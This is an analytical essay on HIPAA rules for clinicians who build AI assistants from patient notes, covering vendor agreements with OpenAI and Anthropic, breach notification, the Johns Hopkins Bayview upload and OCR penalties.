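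With a general assistant that has memory, the physician reverses the order, putting the data in first and thinking of new uses later. The assistant drafts Mrs Doyle's letter on Monday and an email about the rota on Tuesday. On Thursday the physician asks which patients had a low haemoglobin after restarting apixaban, because two cases in a month seems like a lot. Looking into this could improve care, but the notes went in so that the assistant could write letters. The new question is a different use, with its own purpose and its own minimum of necessary data. It may need dates, drug names and blood results, but not home addresses or family circumstances.

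Strictly, the physician should filter the stored notes before asking, but nobody will do this by hand for every question. With memory switched on, the physician may not even know that the assistant has reused them.

The standard doesn't specify how broadly the hospital may describe its purpose for using patient data. If the hospital described the purpose as "helping clinicians with their work", almost any data would be necessary for something, so the standard would exclude very little. If it described the purpose narrowly, as one letter for one patient, each prompt would need its own assessment.

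Limits on patient data are easier to set for a self-built assistant than for an ordinary chat window, because the clinician has already written down the assistant's purpose in its standing instructions. A hospital could approve the discharge-letter assistant with a short entry in its policies. The entry would allow the assistant to write only first drafts of discharge letters, using notes, results and drug changes from the current admission, plus allergies and long-term conditions. It would also require that any examples be invented, that the assistant keep no memory between patients, and that the physician delete each chat once the letter is signed.

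A tired physician can follow an entry like that without having read the regulation. It also gives the compliance office something more definite to check than "reasonable efforts." HIPAA allows hospitals to write such entries, and its provisions on routine disclosures suggest this approach, but an individual physician would not arrive at the same five conditions from the text alone. The entry would have to rely on settings as well as written instructions, because an instruction to ignore other patients' notes is a much weaker safeguard than keeping those notes out of the project.

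The Thursday question would then need a different tool, or at least a separate approval. Some clinicians will find that irritating, and some useful questions will go unasked. This matters little if the hospital can approve a new purpose in an afternoon, but if approval takes four months, the physician may go back to the personal account.

### When leaving data out makes the letter worse

Clinicians can reasonably object that an assistant given less patient data may leave out important history. Suppose Mrs Doyle had a stomach bleed in 2019, and the physician pastes in only the notes from this admission. The assistant's draft for her doctor reports that the hospital restarted apixaban, a blood thinner, and requests a repeat blood count. With the 2019 note, the draft might also have mentioned that bleed, which makes a low haemoglobin on a blood thinner more worrying.

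The physician could have included the old note, but would have had to find it first. Choosing the relevant parts of a long chart requires knowing what is in it, and physicians often want an assistant because they don't have time to read 20 years of notes. An assistant that summarises charts is much less useful if it is given only the parts the physician already considers relevant.

When HHS wrote the treatment exemption, it did not want doctors to withhold information from one another for fear of sending too much. The same reasoning applies fairly well to a contracted assistant that helps one doctor write to another, and it is the best policy argument for the broad reading.

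However, the narrow reading can accommodate most of it. The standard allows the data the purpose requires, and a letter about a patient on a blood thinner must include her history of bleeding to be safe. If clinicians can't know in advance which old notes matter, the hospital can document this to justify searching the whole chart for discharge letters. The greater danger is that a physician who only partly remembers the rule removes too much data and never learns what the letter is missing. A policy should therefore list what to include as well as what to leave out.

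Giving the assistant the whole chart also has a clinical drawback. Old charts contain drugs that the patient stopped years ago and diagnoses that were later ruled out, and a draft may repeat them as current. The standard doesn't address how accurately assistants handle such entries. Some old information is also irrelevant and damaging. For example, a regular doctor receiving a letter about a hip fracture rarely needs to read about an abortion 50 years earlier.

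It seems right to err on the side of giving the assistant more of a patient's record when it works on her letter, as long as the vendor has an agreement with the hospital. OpenAI already has Mrs Doyle's name and her fracture, so adding a dermatology visit from 2008 exposes little more, while omitting the bleed could hurt her. There is no such reason to include notes from the other 290 patients in the project, which contain nothing about her stomach. A hospital with time to enforce only one limit should probably keep the assistant from using other patients' notes, and let it read fairly freely within a single chart.

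## When a vendor agreement makes an upload lawful

A hospital may send OpenAI notes that name the patient only if the patient has authorised it or the hospital has a business associate agreement (BAA) with OpenAI. Hospitals have usually left these contracts to their lawyers, but in 2026 a physician can sign one with OpenAI in the settings of a free account, without telling the hospital. Whether that signature makes the upload lawful depends mostly on who the physician works for, and partly on which features of the assistant the agreement covers.

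### When an AI company becomes a business associate

HHS settled most of this in its 2016 guidance on cloud computing. According to HHS, a cloud firm is a business associate if a covered entity engages it to handle electronic PHI. OpenAI meets that definition for the discharge-letter assistant because it receives the notes, creates a draft from them and keeps both in a saved chat.

A firm that stores only encrypted data is still a business associate, even if it has no key to read it. A cloud firm usually can't call itself a mere conduit, like the postal service, because that exception covers only transmission and the brief storage it involves. An AI company has a weaker case for exemption than either, since its model has to process the note to summarise it. The law firm Crowell & Moring concluded in *The Office of Civil Rights Issues Demanding HIPAA Guidance* (2016) that cloud firms are presumably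 business associates, with very limited exceptions. One exception, noted in HealthWorks Collective's summary of the guidance, is a firm that receives only de-identified data, so a physician who uploads invented letters needs no contract.

A firm can also become a business associate without signing a business associate agreement (BAA). Health Data Management's *New guidance lays out HIPAA obligations for cloud computing* quotes HHS as saying that a firm that meets the definition must follow the HIPAA rules "regardless of whether it has executed a BAA". Read literally, this could make OpenAI the business associate of a hospital it didn't know about because one physician pasted notes into a Pro account.

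That probably overstates OpenAI's exposure. HealthWorks Collective adds that a firm's duties begin only when it knows, or should know, about the violation, unless it was wilfully ignorant. OpenAI forbids PHI in accounts without a BAA, which helps it argue that it didn't know, and the hospital never engaged OpenAI. With a personal account, then, the hospital bears nearly all the legal risk.

Storing patient data with a vendor without a business associate agreement (BAA) can be expensive. Password Protected's *Cloud Hosts Are Business Associates Under HIPAA Security Rule* (2016) describes a $2.7 million settlement with a covered entity that had stored patient data on a cloud server without one. Health Data Management reports that the server held data on more than 3,000 patients.

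Customers keep some responsibility after signing a BAA. HHS expects them to understand a cloud service well enough to analyse its risks themselves, and it does not blame a vendor for failures that are solely the customer's. For example, OpenAI would not be at fault if the physician shared a project with the wrong person.

### What the agreement must contain

The requirements are in 45 CFR 164.504(e). HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* (2013) breaks them into ten terms. The contract must:

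1. State which uses and disclosures of PHI the vendor may make.
2. Bar all others, unless the law requires them.
3. Require safeguards, including those in the Security Rule.
4. Require the vendor to report any use or disclosure outside the contract, including breaches.
5. Require it to help when patients ask to see or correct their records, or ask who has received them.
6. Hold it to the Privacy Rule wherever it carries out the covered entity's own duties.
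7. Open its relevant books and practices to HHS.
8. Require it to return or destroy all PHI when the contract ends, if feasible.
9. Bind its subcontractors to the same restrictions.
10. Let the covered entity end the contract if the vendor violates a material term.

The uses a BAA permits are often vaguer than a patient might expect. HHS lets the parties either list the purposes or refer to the main service agreement. The BAA OpenAI published in November 2024 does the latter, allowing the company to use PHI to perform its obligations and exercise its rights under the main agreement. Google (2021) does much the same for Workspace, its office software. Neither BAA mentions training AI models. OpenAI promises not to train on content from its clinician and hospital products, but a careful customer would look for that promise in the service agreement as well as on a help page.

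*Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, recommends that hospitals' contracts define data retention and restrict reuse. It also recommends that hospitals avoid or limit training on PHI unless the model runs in a closed environment built by or for them. This is good advice for a customer that can negotiate, but a physician clicking through a standard form can't negotiate the terms.

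Under the rule on subcontractors, if OpenAI keeps chats on another company's servers, that company is also a business associate. The hospital doesn't need a separate agreement with that company because OpenAI must bind it by contract.

The duty to return or destroy data applies when the contract ends, not when the physician finishes a letter. OpenAI's 2024 BAA requires the company to certify the return or destruction if the customer asks in writing. Until then, data can keep accumulating in the project. According to OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026), ordinary enterprise workspaces keep content for the whole contract unless a user deletes it or the customer sets a shorter period.

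In the 2024 BAA, the parties agree that everything the customer sends is the minimum necessary for OpenAI to do its work. A hospital that lets the assistant send a 20-year chart has therefore agreed that OpenAI needed all of it. This protects OpenAI in a dispute with the hospital, but OCR would still ask whether OpenAI needed the whole chart.

### Which accounts can have one

The account type decides whether a BAA is available at all. The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms as of late 2026.

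| Account | BAA available? | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro or Business | No | |
| Claude Free, Pro, Max, Ultra or Team | No | |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | Yes | The individual clinician |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare | Yes | The organisation |
| Claude Enterprise | Yes | The organisation's "Primary Owner" |
| OpenAI's programming interface | Yes | The customer, after OpenAI reviews its request |
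| Anthropic's programming interface | Yes | The Primary Owner, who must then ask Anthropic to turn it on |

Neither ChatGPT Business nor Claude Team comes with a BAA, but a clinic with six staff could easily buy one by mistake because both sound like responsible choices.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare* describes a hospital product in which administrators decide who can use which features and the workspace keeps audit logs. Anthropic's equivalent is quicker to set up. According to Anthropic's *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans*, the Primary Owner downloads the business associate agreement (BAA) and a guide, then clicks to accept. Nobody can change the agreement's text, and the organisation can't reverse its acceptance from its settings.

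A programming interface, or API, lets a customer's own software send text to the model, which suits the scripts that staff now write with AI coding assistants. OpenAI doesn't require an enterprise contract for an API BAA. It asks for an email about the company and the intended use, replies within a day or two, and approves most requests. The customer's account must also have a special retention setting before any PHI is sent through the API. A nurse whose script already works may see no reason to wait for the BAA or the setting.

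A BAA does not cover every feature. The next table shows which parts of a self-built assistant it covers, according to OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* and Anthropic's list for Claude Enterprise.

| Part of the assistant | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Project in chat, with instructions and files | Covered | Covered |
| Skill (a reusable set of instructions) | Covered | Available but not covered |
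| Web search | Covered | Covered |
| Outside service that an app connects to | Not automatically covered | Not covered |
| Memory | "Improved memory", which draws on past chats, is not covered | Covered in tools that keep it on the user's own computer, after extra configuration |
| Task that starts by itself when something happens in a connected app | Not covered | Not on the covered list |

If the physician packages the letter-writing instructions as a skill, the BAA covers them at OpenAI but not at Anthropic, even if the wording is identical. The physician can't tell this from trying the feature, because it works whether or not the BAA covers it.

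The lists also change. OpenAI's March 2026 guide barred PHI from web search in ordinary enterprise workspaces because queries could reach outside search companies. The newer list covers web search in eligible workspaces, which use OpenAI's own index. OpenAI warns that the list may not yet include recent features and that an unlisted feature is not automatically covered. A large hospital can ask someone to check the list every month, but few solo practitioners are likely to do so.

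How long a vendor keeps data can depend on the model as well as the account. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for some models, including Claude Fable 5, so an organisation that has arranged for no retention can't use them without Anthropic's express permission.

### ChatGPT for Clinicians

OpenAI's clinician product is unusual because an individual physician can obtain the BAA. The physician needs a ChatGPT account, a licence that an outside company can verify, and a National Provider Identifier, the number that US providers use for billing. Once verified, the physician accepts a service agreement and gets a new workspace. The BAA is a separate step under Settings, then Agreements, and OpenAI tells clinicians not to enter PHI until it is in place.

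The list of eligible clinicians includes nurse practitioners but not registered nurses. A ward nurse who wants to write patient leaflets still has only the hospital's tools or a consumer account.

The physician keeps the old workspace alongside the new one and can switch between them from a menu. The project with 40 letters stays in the old Pro workspace, which no BAA covers, and moving the letters to the new one doesn't undo the original upload. Whether a later upload is covered depends on which workspace the physician has open, and the two are presumably easy to confuse at the end of a shift.

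Within a product covered by a business associate agreement (BAA), the physician can rebuild nearly the whole assistant. The physician needs to check which version of memory is on, because OpenAI's BAA excludes the improved version. OpenAI says this version is off by default in hospital workspaces, but doesn't state the default for individual clinicians.

This is a good product for a solo family doctor, who can sign the agreement without anyone else's approval. Before it existed, the doctor would have had to buy an enterprise plan, or apply for the API and find someone to build on it.

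An employed physician can follow the same steps. OpenAI's list of requirements doesn't include the employer's consent, and a clinician may enrol even if the hospital already pays for ChatGPT for Healthcare. The hospital's BAA wouldn't cover this second workspace, because the physician is a separate customer.

OpenAI says clinicians must not enter PHI unless "you are authorized to sign a BAA for your account". A lawyer would read this as a question about the power to bind the hospital, but a physician could reasonably think they are authorised because the account is theirs. Google's wording is harder to misread. It requires the person to have "full legal authority to bind Customer" and says anyone without it should not click to accept.

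### If the physician had no authority to sign

HIPAA requires a business associate agreement (BAA) to be between the covered entity and its business associate, and for the hospital's patients, the covered entity is the hospital. An employed physician who signs in a personal capacity is the wrong party, and one who signs for the hospital needs authority to do so. HHS notes that its sample terms alone may not make a binding contract under state law, so whether the BAA binds the hospital also depends on state law.

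Under ordinary principles of agency, the physician's signature could bind the hospital in three ways. First, the hospital may have given the physician authority to sign through a policy or job description. This is unlikely for a staff physician but plausible for a department head.

The hospital may also have led OpenAI to believe that the physician could sign contracts on its behalf. This would be hard to show, because the impression has to come from something the hospital did, and the hospital did nothing. A medical licence is no evidence of that power. OpenAI's own warning about authority also makes it harder to argue that the company simply assumed the physician had it.

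Finally, the hospital could find out about the contract and approve it afterwards. That would probably make future uploads lawful, but it is less likely to make the earlier ones lawful, because HHS expects the BAA to be in place before a cloud firm handles PHI.

OCR does not appear to have addressed a BAA that an employee signed without authority. Most likely, the hospital has no BAA in that case, and the upload is an impermissible disclosure, just as it was from the Pro account.

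The patients are still better off than they would be if the same letters were in a Pro account, and a privacy officer who found the workspace should be less alarmed. OpenAI doesn't train on the notes, and because it has offered a business associate agreement for the workspace, it can hardly claim not to know that the workspace may hold protected health information. If OpenAI meets the definition of a business associate, the Security Rule binds it whether or not the agreement is valid.

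But two of the protections on HHS's list do not work as intended. The vendor has to report incidents to the covered entity, but OpenAI's 2024 BAA requires it to report to the "Customer", which in an individual workspace is the physician. The hospital might learn that an intruder got into the account only if the physician passed on the report.

A similar problem affects the return or destruction of data. If the physician moves to another hospital, the contract with OpenAI continues because it was never tied to the job, and it does not require anyone to delete the first hospital's letters when the physician leaves.

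The physician may also have taken on personal risk. Under the 2024 BAA, the customer warrants that it has obtained and documented any permissions needed. OpenAI's liability is capped at the greater of $1 million or three times the past year's fees, but the customer's liability has no such cap. The agreement that individual clinicians see may have milder terms, but a physician should read it before signing.

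Some hospital physicians also run their own practice, such as a small Saturday clinic that bills insurers under its own name. Such a physician can sign the vendor agreement for the clinic's patients, so the clinic's notes may go into the workspace, but not the hospital's. Under OpenAI's guide for business customers, one customer may handle data from several covered entities if each gives permission, and must delete an entity's data when that permission ends. The physician would therefore still need the hospital's consent to add its notes.

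Anthropic avoids most of these problems by not offering BAAs on individual plans. But some Enterprise plans are self-service, so a department head could open one, become its "Primary Owner" (a role in the software), and click to accept a BAA that the hospital's lawyers had never seen.

### When another company's app joins in

Even if the right person has signed the vendor agreement, the physician might connect an app that checks drug interactions, made by a small company that has no contract with OpenAI or the hospital. The assistant would then send the app Mrs Doyle's age, drugs, latest blood results and record number.

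OpenAI's BAA doesn't cover what the app's maker does with this information. OpenAI lists the use of apps among its covered functions, but warns that a connected service isn't necessarily covered just because the feature is available. The app's maker is legally a new vendor of the hospital's rather than OpenAI's subcontractor, because the physician chose it and OpenAI didn't hire it to help run ChatGPT. The hospital therefore needs a BAA with the maker too.

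The same test applies when a physician connects a Google account to ChatGPT. If the hospital has a Google Workspace BAA and the physician connects a hospital Drive account, Google's agreement can cover the copy in Drive, and OpenAI's can cover the copy in the chat. If the physician connects a personal Gmail account, no agreement covers Google's copy. Google's BAA also excludes PHI that a customer handles in third-party applications, so it doesn't cover the data in ChatGPT.

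GPTs made by outsiders are harder to judge because the chat may look the same whether or not a GPT sends data to its maker. One that contains only instructions may send nothing, while another may pass each note to its maker's server for formatting. OpenAI's guide leaves customers to review each GPT and advises clinicians not to share PHI with third-party GPTs or apps without the appropriate permissions and agreements.

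A hospital can enforce that by turning apps off. When an organisation uses Claude Enterprise's HIPAA configuration for tools that run on staff computers, connectors to services such as Gmail and Google Drive stay off until an Owner turns each one on. Individual clinicians have no such administrator, so no one else can refuse an app they want to use.

### Sharing the assistant with colleagues

The physician's BAA does not cover the two junior colleagues who still want to use the assistant, because OpenAI directs anyone who needs an agreement for several users to ChatGPT for Healthcare. If each colleague signed an individual BAA instead, the hospital would have patient data under three contracts it had not read.

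In a hospital workspace, the contract covers all three, but it governs only what OpenAI does with the data, not whether a colleague may read letters about patients they never treated. Under OpenAI's guide, enterprise customers should enable sharing only if they have determined that everyone in the workspace may see any PHI that others share. Few hospitals could conclude that about a workspace that includes billing staff and researchers, so most would have to limit sharing to smaller groups or keep PHI out of shared projects.

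A feature can be covered by a BAA and still expose patient data. OpenAI's list of covered features includes publishing GPTs outside the workspace and publishing websites to the public internet. A physician who published the discharge-letter GPT with the real letters in its files would disclose 40 patients' information to the public through a covered feature. Anthropic says of its own list that "covered" means only that the BAA applies, and that the organisation still has to decide whether to allow the feature.

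The physician can avoid all this by emailing only the instructions, which each colleague can paste into whichever account the hospital has approved.

### A model with no vendor

Some developers release open-weight AI models, whose trained files anyone can download and run. The physician could put one on a personal laptop, add the 40 letters and paste in each day's notes.

No business associate agreement is needed here, because HHS's guidance concerns cloud firms that are legally separate from the covered entity, and no outside firm, including the model's developer, creates, receives, keeps or transmits protected health information (PHI). Since the physician belongs to the hospital's workforce, running the model is probably a use of PHI rather than a disclosure.

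The Security Rule still applies to the laptop, even if the hospital doesn't know the laptop exists. Using a private model won't help if someone steals the laptop and its disk isn't encrypted. The hospital also has no contract under which to demand the letters back when the physician leaves, though it can still demand them from the physician as a former employee.

A physician who runs the assistant on a laptop can still involve a vendor without noticing. If the laptop backs up to a cloud service, that service holds PHI and needs a BAA, even if it can't read the encrypted files. The same is true if the physician rents a more powerful server because the laptop is too slow.

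The word "local" in product names adds to the confusion. OpenAI's Codex Local and the "local mode" of Anthropic's Claude Code run on the user's computer but send text to the company's models. OpenAI's BAA covers the PHI that reaches OpenAI, but not the program on the customer's machine or any outside services it contacts. Anthropic covers local mode only under certain settings. As a rough test of whether a model runs on the laptop, the physician can turn off the wifi and see if it still writes the letter.

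For an employed physician, a local model on an encrypted computer that the hospital owns and manages may be the easiest arrangement to defend. It doesn't depend on a vendor's promises about training or retention, and the hospital can monitor the computer. A local model on a personal laptop has the same legal advantage over using OpenAI's service, but the hospital can barely monitor the laptop.

### Should individual clinicians be able to sign?

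The case for individual BAAs starts with clinicians who already use unapproved tools because they have no approved one that can do the job. If they are refused a BAA, they keep putting patients' notes in consumer accounts, where the vendor may train on the notes and has made no commitments under HIPAA.

*Keeping Patients First* (2026), an OpenAI policy paper, argues more broadly that policymakers should let licensed professionals deploy AI tools within the professional standards that already bind them. The argument has some merit, since physicians make riskier decisions every day than which program drafts a letter, and medicine has long trusted them to.

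However, a licence makes a physician answerable for the patient's care without giving them power over the hospital's records or the means to protect them. Morgan Lewis advises organisations to map how PHI enters and leaves an AI system and to update the map as the tools change, which a physician working alone almost certainly won't do. An individual BAA can also make matters worse, because a physician who felt uneasy about the Pro account may stop worrying and upload more after signing an agreement with "HIPAA" in the title.

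OpenAI's marketing to hospitals supports this objection. OpenAI urges them to "move from ad-hoc AI use" to a platform they control, while its free clinician product makes ad hoc use easier. The access argument is also weakest where the hospital already has ChatGPT for Healthcare, yet OpenAI lets clinicians at those hospitals enrol in the free product. OpenAI would have a better case if some hospitals gave the paid product to only a few departments.

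On balance, individual BAAs clearly benefit clinicians who own their practices. For employed clinicians, they improve how the vendor handles the data but probably don't make the upload lawful. They also let both the physician and the vendor proceed as though the upload were lawful.

OpenAI could fix much of this at sign-up. It could ask whether the clinician owns the practice, and require those who don't to get their employer's confirmation. If the hospital is already a customer, OpenAI could send the clinician to the hospital's workspace. OpenAI would lose some users by doing this.

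A hospital that can't afford an enterprise plan could already authorise named physicians to sign on its behalf, after checking that the agreement names the hospital as the customer. In return, each physician would register the workspace, leave outside apps disconnected, forward any notice from OpenAI the same day, and delete the hospital's data before leaving. The hospital would still have no logs, but it would know which physicians had workspaces, and it would have agreed to the contract it is responsible for.

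## Detecting and punishing an unlawful upload

If no valid agreement covers the physician's account, uploading 40 letters that name patients is an unlawful disclosure. The hospital then has to decide whether it counts as a breach, tell the patients and HHS if it does, and discipline the physician. In practice, the hospital takes these steps only after someone other than the physician finds out about the upload.

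### When an upload counts as a breach

eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* defines a breach as an acquisition, access, use or disclosure of PHI that the Privacy Rule does not permit and that compromises the information's security or privacy. The duty to notify covers only "unsecured" PHI. HHS's explanation for organisations, *Breach Notification Rule*, lists encryption and destruction as the ways to secure it. Encryption between the physician's browser and OpenAI doesn't secure the PHI from OpenAI, which receives text it can read.

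The rule does not count three kinds of accident as breaches. The first exclusion would cover a nurse who opens the wrong chart in good faith and closes it again. The second would cover a doctor who mistakenly sends a chart to a colleague at the same hospital who is also authorised to see patient information, provided that nobody misuses it. The third applies when the hospital believes in good faith that the recipient could not reasonably have kept the information, as when a receptionist hands papers to the wrong patient and takes them straight back. None of these fits the 40 letters, because the physician uploaded them on purpose, OpenAI is not part of the hospital, and ChatGPT projects are designed to keep files.

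The hospital must presume that any other impermissible disclosure is a breach, and it bears the burden of proving otherwise. To do so, it needs a risk assessment that demonstrates a low probability that the information was compromised. The assessment must consider at least four factors: what the information was and how easily someone could identify the patients from it, who received it, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the hospital has since reduced the risk. HHS also lets the hospital skip the assessment and notify the patients.

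An assessment could reach different results for two accounts that both lack a valid agreement. If the physician used ChatGPT for Clinicians and signed a BAA without authority, the hospital could cite OpenAI's commitments on safeguards and training, which don't come with a personal Pro account, and would have a fair argument that the probability of compromise is low. The hospital might then not have to notify 40 patients, even though the BAA probably doesn't make the upload lawful.

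### Who the hospital must tell, and when

The hospital must notify patients without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after it discovers the breach. The notice normally goes by first-class mail and must explain in plain language what happened, what kinds of information were involved, what patients can do to protect themselves, and what the hospital is doing about it.

If a breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must report it to HHS when it notifies the patients, and HHS publishes it. For a smaller breach, the hospital keeps a log and reports to HHS within 60 days after the end of the calendar year. The hospital must also notify the media if a breach affects more than 500 residents of a single state or jurisdiction. In an HHS example that Bricker's *HIPAA Regulations* reproduces, a breach affects 200 people in each of Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia. The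 organisation has to tell HHS and all 600 people, but not the media.

These thresholds are quite lenient for a self-built assistant. The discharge-letter project starts with 40 patients and adds about 250 a year, so it would take almost two years to reach 500. If the hospital discovered the project before then, it would not have to tell the press, and the case would not appear on HHS's public list. One careless spreadsheet upload can pass 500 patients immediately, even if it reveals much less about each patient than a discharge letter.

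The 60 days run from the day the hospital discovers the breach. According to eCFR, that is the first day that any workforce member or agent other than the physician knows about it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. Suppose a junior colleague joins the shared project in March, sees letters about patients from another ward and realises that the account is personal. The hospital's deadline arrives in May, even if the compliance office first hears about the project in August. Because of the reasonable diligence test, a hospital doesn't necessarily delay the deadline by avoiding questions.

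### Johns Hopkins Bayview

Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore had to work through these steps in autumn 2026, after an employee uploaded a spreadsheet on 3,182 patients to an unapproved public AI tool. The fullest account is *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026), a local news report that relays the hospital's statements. The spreadsheet covered admissions and treatment between May and September 2026 and may have included names, admission and treatment dates, medical record numbers, account numbers, departments, medications and healthcare providers' names. It did not contain Social Security numbers or financial account information.

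The public accounts do not establish that the employee was a clinician or was building an assistant. The employee could equally have been an administrator who wanted help with a spreadsheet formula. The breach rule applies the same way in either case.

The table applies the four factors to what Bayview has made public.

| Factor | Facts at Bayview | Does it support a "low probability" of compromise? |
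|---|---|---|
| Nature of the information | Names and record numbers alongside medications and departments | No. Nobody needs to re-identify the patients, and a drug often reveals the diagnosis |
| Who received it | The company behind a public AI tool that Bayview had not approved | Not much. The company is no thief, but an unapproved tool probably came without a BAA |
| Whether anyone acquired or viewed it | The employee uploaded the file to the company's platform; it is not known whether a person there looked at it | No. The company acquired the file whether or not anyone read it |
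| Reduction of the risk | Bayview told the employee to delete the material and asked the company to delete it too | Somewhat, and more if the company confirmed the deletion |

An AI company probably has no interest in 3,182 patients in Baltimore, but a hospital would take a risk by relying on that argument to avoid notifying them, because the file contains names and the hospital bears the burden of proof. Bayview notified the patients, and may or may not have done an assessment first.

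Bayview began mailing letters on 22 October. The date of discovery isn't public, but the spreadsheet contained data from September, so the employee presumably uploaded it on or after 1 September. The first letters therefore went out at most 51 days after the upload, within the 60-day limit regardless of the discovery date. Bayview also had to report to HHS at once, and to notify the media if more than 500 of the patients lived in Maryland, which is very likely.

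Each letter offered 12 months of free credit monitoring, which is standard after a data breach but poorly suited to this one. Credit monitoring can alert patients to loans opened in their names, but opening a loan would be difficult with a record number and a list of drugs. The service cannot detect whether someone has learned which drugs a patient takes.

### What deletion can undo

Bayview directed the employee to delete the original prompt, the conversation that followed and the uploaded document from the tool's history. It also asked the company to delete the information. Loma Linda University Health and Weill Cornell made similar requests after their own incidents.

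Deleting the chat is worthwhile because a hacker who later guesses the employee's password, or a colleague who joins a shared project, won't find the file in the account. Deletion also counts in the hospital's favour under the fourth factor. But it doesn't make the earlier disclosure lawful, and if the company has already trained a model on the text, it won't remove what the model learned from it.

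Whether the deletion is complete depends on the tool. In ChatGPT, deleting the three things on Bayview's list could still leave copies in the file library, in memory or with an outside app. OpenAI could look for them, but a personal account belongs to the employee, so the company may reasonably refuse a request from anyone else. The hospital will usually do better if the employee makes the request from the account and passes on the reply.

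Staff at two mental health facilities run by Washington state put patient information into ChatGPT, and according to 葉, the facilities told them to delete everything they had uploaded before deleting their accounts. That order is better than closing the account first, which may leave the contents behind. Before any deletion, though, the hospital should record which patients appear in the account, because it has to write to each of them. A frightened physician who deletes a project on hearing of an investigation may destroy the only list of those patients.

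### How hospitals find uploads

Bayview found its upload during an internal review, but the public accounts don't include details of that review. Weill Cornell took at least 11 weeks to find uploads from June. Hospitals generally have four ways to find out about an upload: a filter on their own network or computers, the logs of their record system, a report from a colleague, and a confession.

Filters scan text leaving the hospital and block it if it resembles patient data. USA Health, the University of South Alabama's health system, blocks information that appears to be PHI from reaching unapproved platforms, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Filtering is the only method that can prevent an upload as well as detect it. It works best on data with a recognisable form, such as a column of record numbers, and might well miss a patient described in ordinary prose, such as a retired principal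 called Peg.

The filter also covers only machines that USA Health owns. It can't stop a physician from photographing the screen with a phone or from copying text on a personal laptop at home.

Figures from network monitoring also can't include what staff do on their own phones and connections. Netskope, a company that sells such monitoring, found that 81% of data policy violations in healthcare involved regulated health data, as the HIPAA Journal reports. Medical Economics' *Health care workers are leaking patient data through AI tools, cloud apps* adds that staff often upload sensitive data to tools that don't comply with HIPAA. The 81% is a share of the violations that Netskope's software detected, so it doesn't show what proportion of staff upload patient data.

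Record system logs are better at catching snooping than unlawful uploads. Johns Hopkins has used software called Protenus for years to alert its privacy office to improper access, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Don't Access That Medical Record If You Don't Have To* (2018). Such software can flag a clerk who opens a neighbour's chart, because the clerk has no work reason to open it. But the physician with 40 letters had treated all 40 patients, so opening their charts looks like ordinary work.

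A search of the logs would also have to pick out those 40 charts from a great many other entries. Bluesight, which sells privacy monitoring software, estimates that the average hospital generates 60 million events worth auditing. It also points out that when staff use AI informally, the hospital has no record that would show how many patients an upload affected.

AI agents, which carry out tasks in other software on a person's behalf, could make logs harder to interpret. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes unauthorised agents as a new security problem for hospitals. If an agent works through the physician's login, the log may show the physician opening a chart that the agent opened. The agent would stand out if it opened 200 charts in a minute, but probably not if it opened only the charts of that day's patients.

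The hospital's remaining option is to rely on people to report uploads. A colleague who shares the project can see what is in it, and so can anyone who walks past the screen. The physician who made the upload knows more, but has reason to fear the sanctions that HIPAA requires. Those sanctions need only be "appropriate", so the hospital could decide in advance that physicians who report their own upload within a week and provide a list of the patients will get retraining and a note on file, while those who hide an upload could be dismissed. This policy would probably uncover more personal AI accounts than another filter would, and it would cost very little.

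### What OCR can charge the hospital

Once OCR knows about a breach, it can fine the hospital. HIPAA has four tiers of civil penalty, based on how much the hospital was to blame. The current amounts took effect on 28 January 2026 under HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026). *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), has since called off that year's further increase, so the January amounts appear to still apply.

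The penalty rules set one yearly cap for all four tiers. In 2019, OCR decided that Congress had meant the caps for the first three tiers to be much lower, and announced caps of $25,000, $100,000 and $250,000 before inflation, as Nixon Peabody's *OCR revises HIPAA annual penalty limits to address culpability* (2019) explains. OCR adopted these lower caps under its enforcement discretion and has not withdrawn them, according to the HIPAA Journal. The last column below adjusts them for inflation.

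| How much the hospital was to blame | Minimum per violation | Yearly cap in the rules | Cap OCR applies, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| It did not know, and reasonable diligence would not have told it | $145 | $2,190,294 | $36,500 |
| It had reasonable cause, short of wilful neglect | $1,461 | $2,190,294 | $146,000 |
| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,602 | $2,190,294 | $365,000 |
| Wilful neglect, not corrected | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 |

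In the first three tiers, the maximum penalty for one violation is $73,011. The caps apply to violations of the same provision in one calendar year.

The choice of cap can matter more than the penalty per violation. Suppose OCR treated a spreadsheet of 3,182 patients as 3,182 violations by a hospital that could not have known of them. The minimum penalty would be $461,390, but the lower cap would reduce it to about $36,500. If the violations were due to reasonable cause, the minimum would be more than $4.6 million, and the cap would reduce it to about $146,000. For the 40 letters, the minimum would be $5,800 in the lowest tier and $58,440 in the next. Most of these sums would be minor for a large hospital but significant for a solo family doctor.

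A hospital may also avoid a penalty altogether, because 45 CFR 160.410 bars OCR from fining an organisation that was not wilfully neglectful and that corrected the violation within 30 days of when it knew, or should have known, about it. It is debatable whether a hospital can "correct" a disclosure once OpenAI has received the letters. But the defence gives it a good reason to act in the first month instead of waiting for the 60-day deadline.

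A hospital that notes unapproved AI use in its risk analysis and then ignores it risks penalties in the wilful neglect tier, which covers conscious failure to comply and reckless indifference.

### What OCR has pursued

A settlement can far exceed these figures, because OCR may allege violations of several provisions over several years. Baker Donelson's *Insider Threats Are Just as Dangerous as Ransomware* describes an $800,000 settlement with a large Florida health care provider, which OCR announced on 28 May 2025. A former non-clinical employee of a physician's practice had kept access to the provider's record system and allegedly used it to view and share a patient's information.

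The case didn't involve AI, but it is useful for judging self-built assistants. It concerned only one patient, so even a small incident can be expensive. OCR also pursued the organisation, more for failing to control access and review activity in its system than for the insider's motives. A hospital that never looked for unapproved AI use would be open to similar criticism. But the Florida provider could have closed the account, whereas a hospital can't close a personal ChatGPT account, and OCR would have to decide how much monitoring was reasonable.

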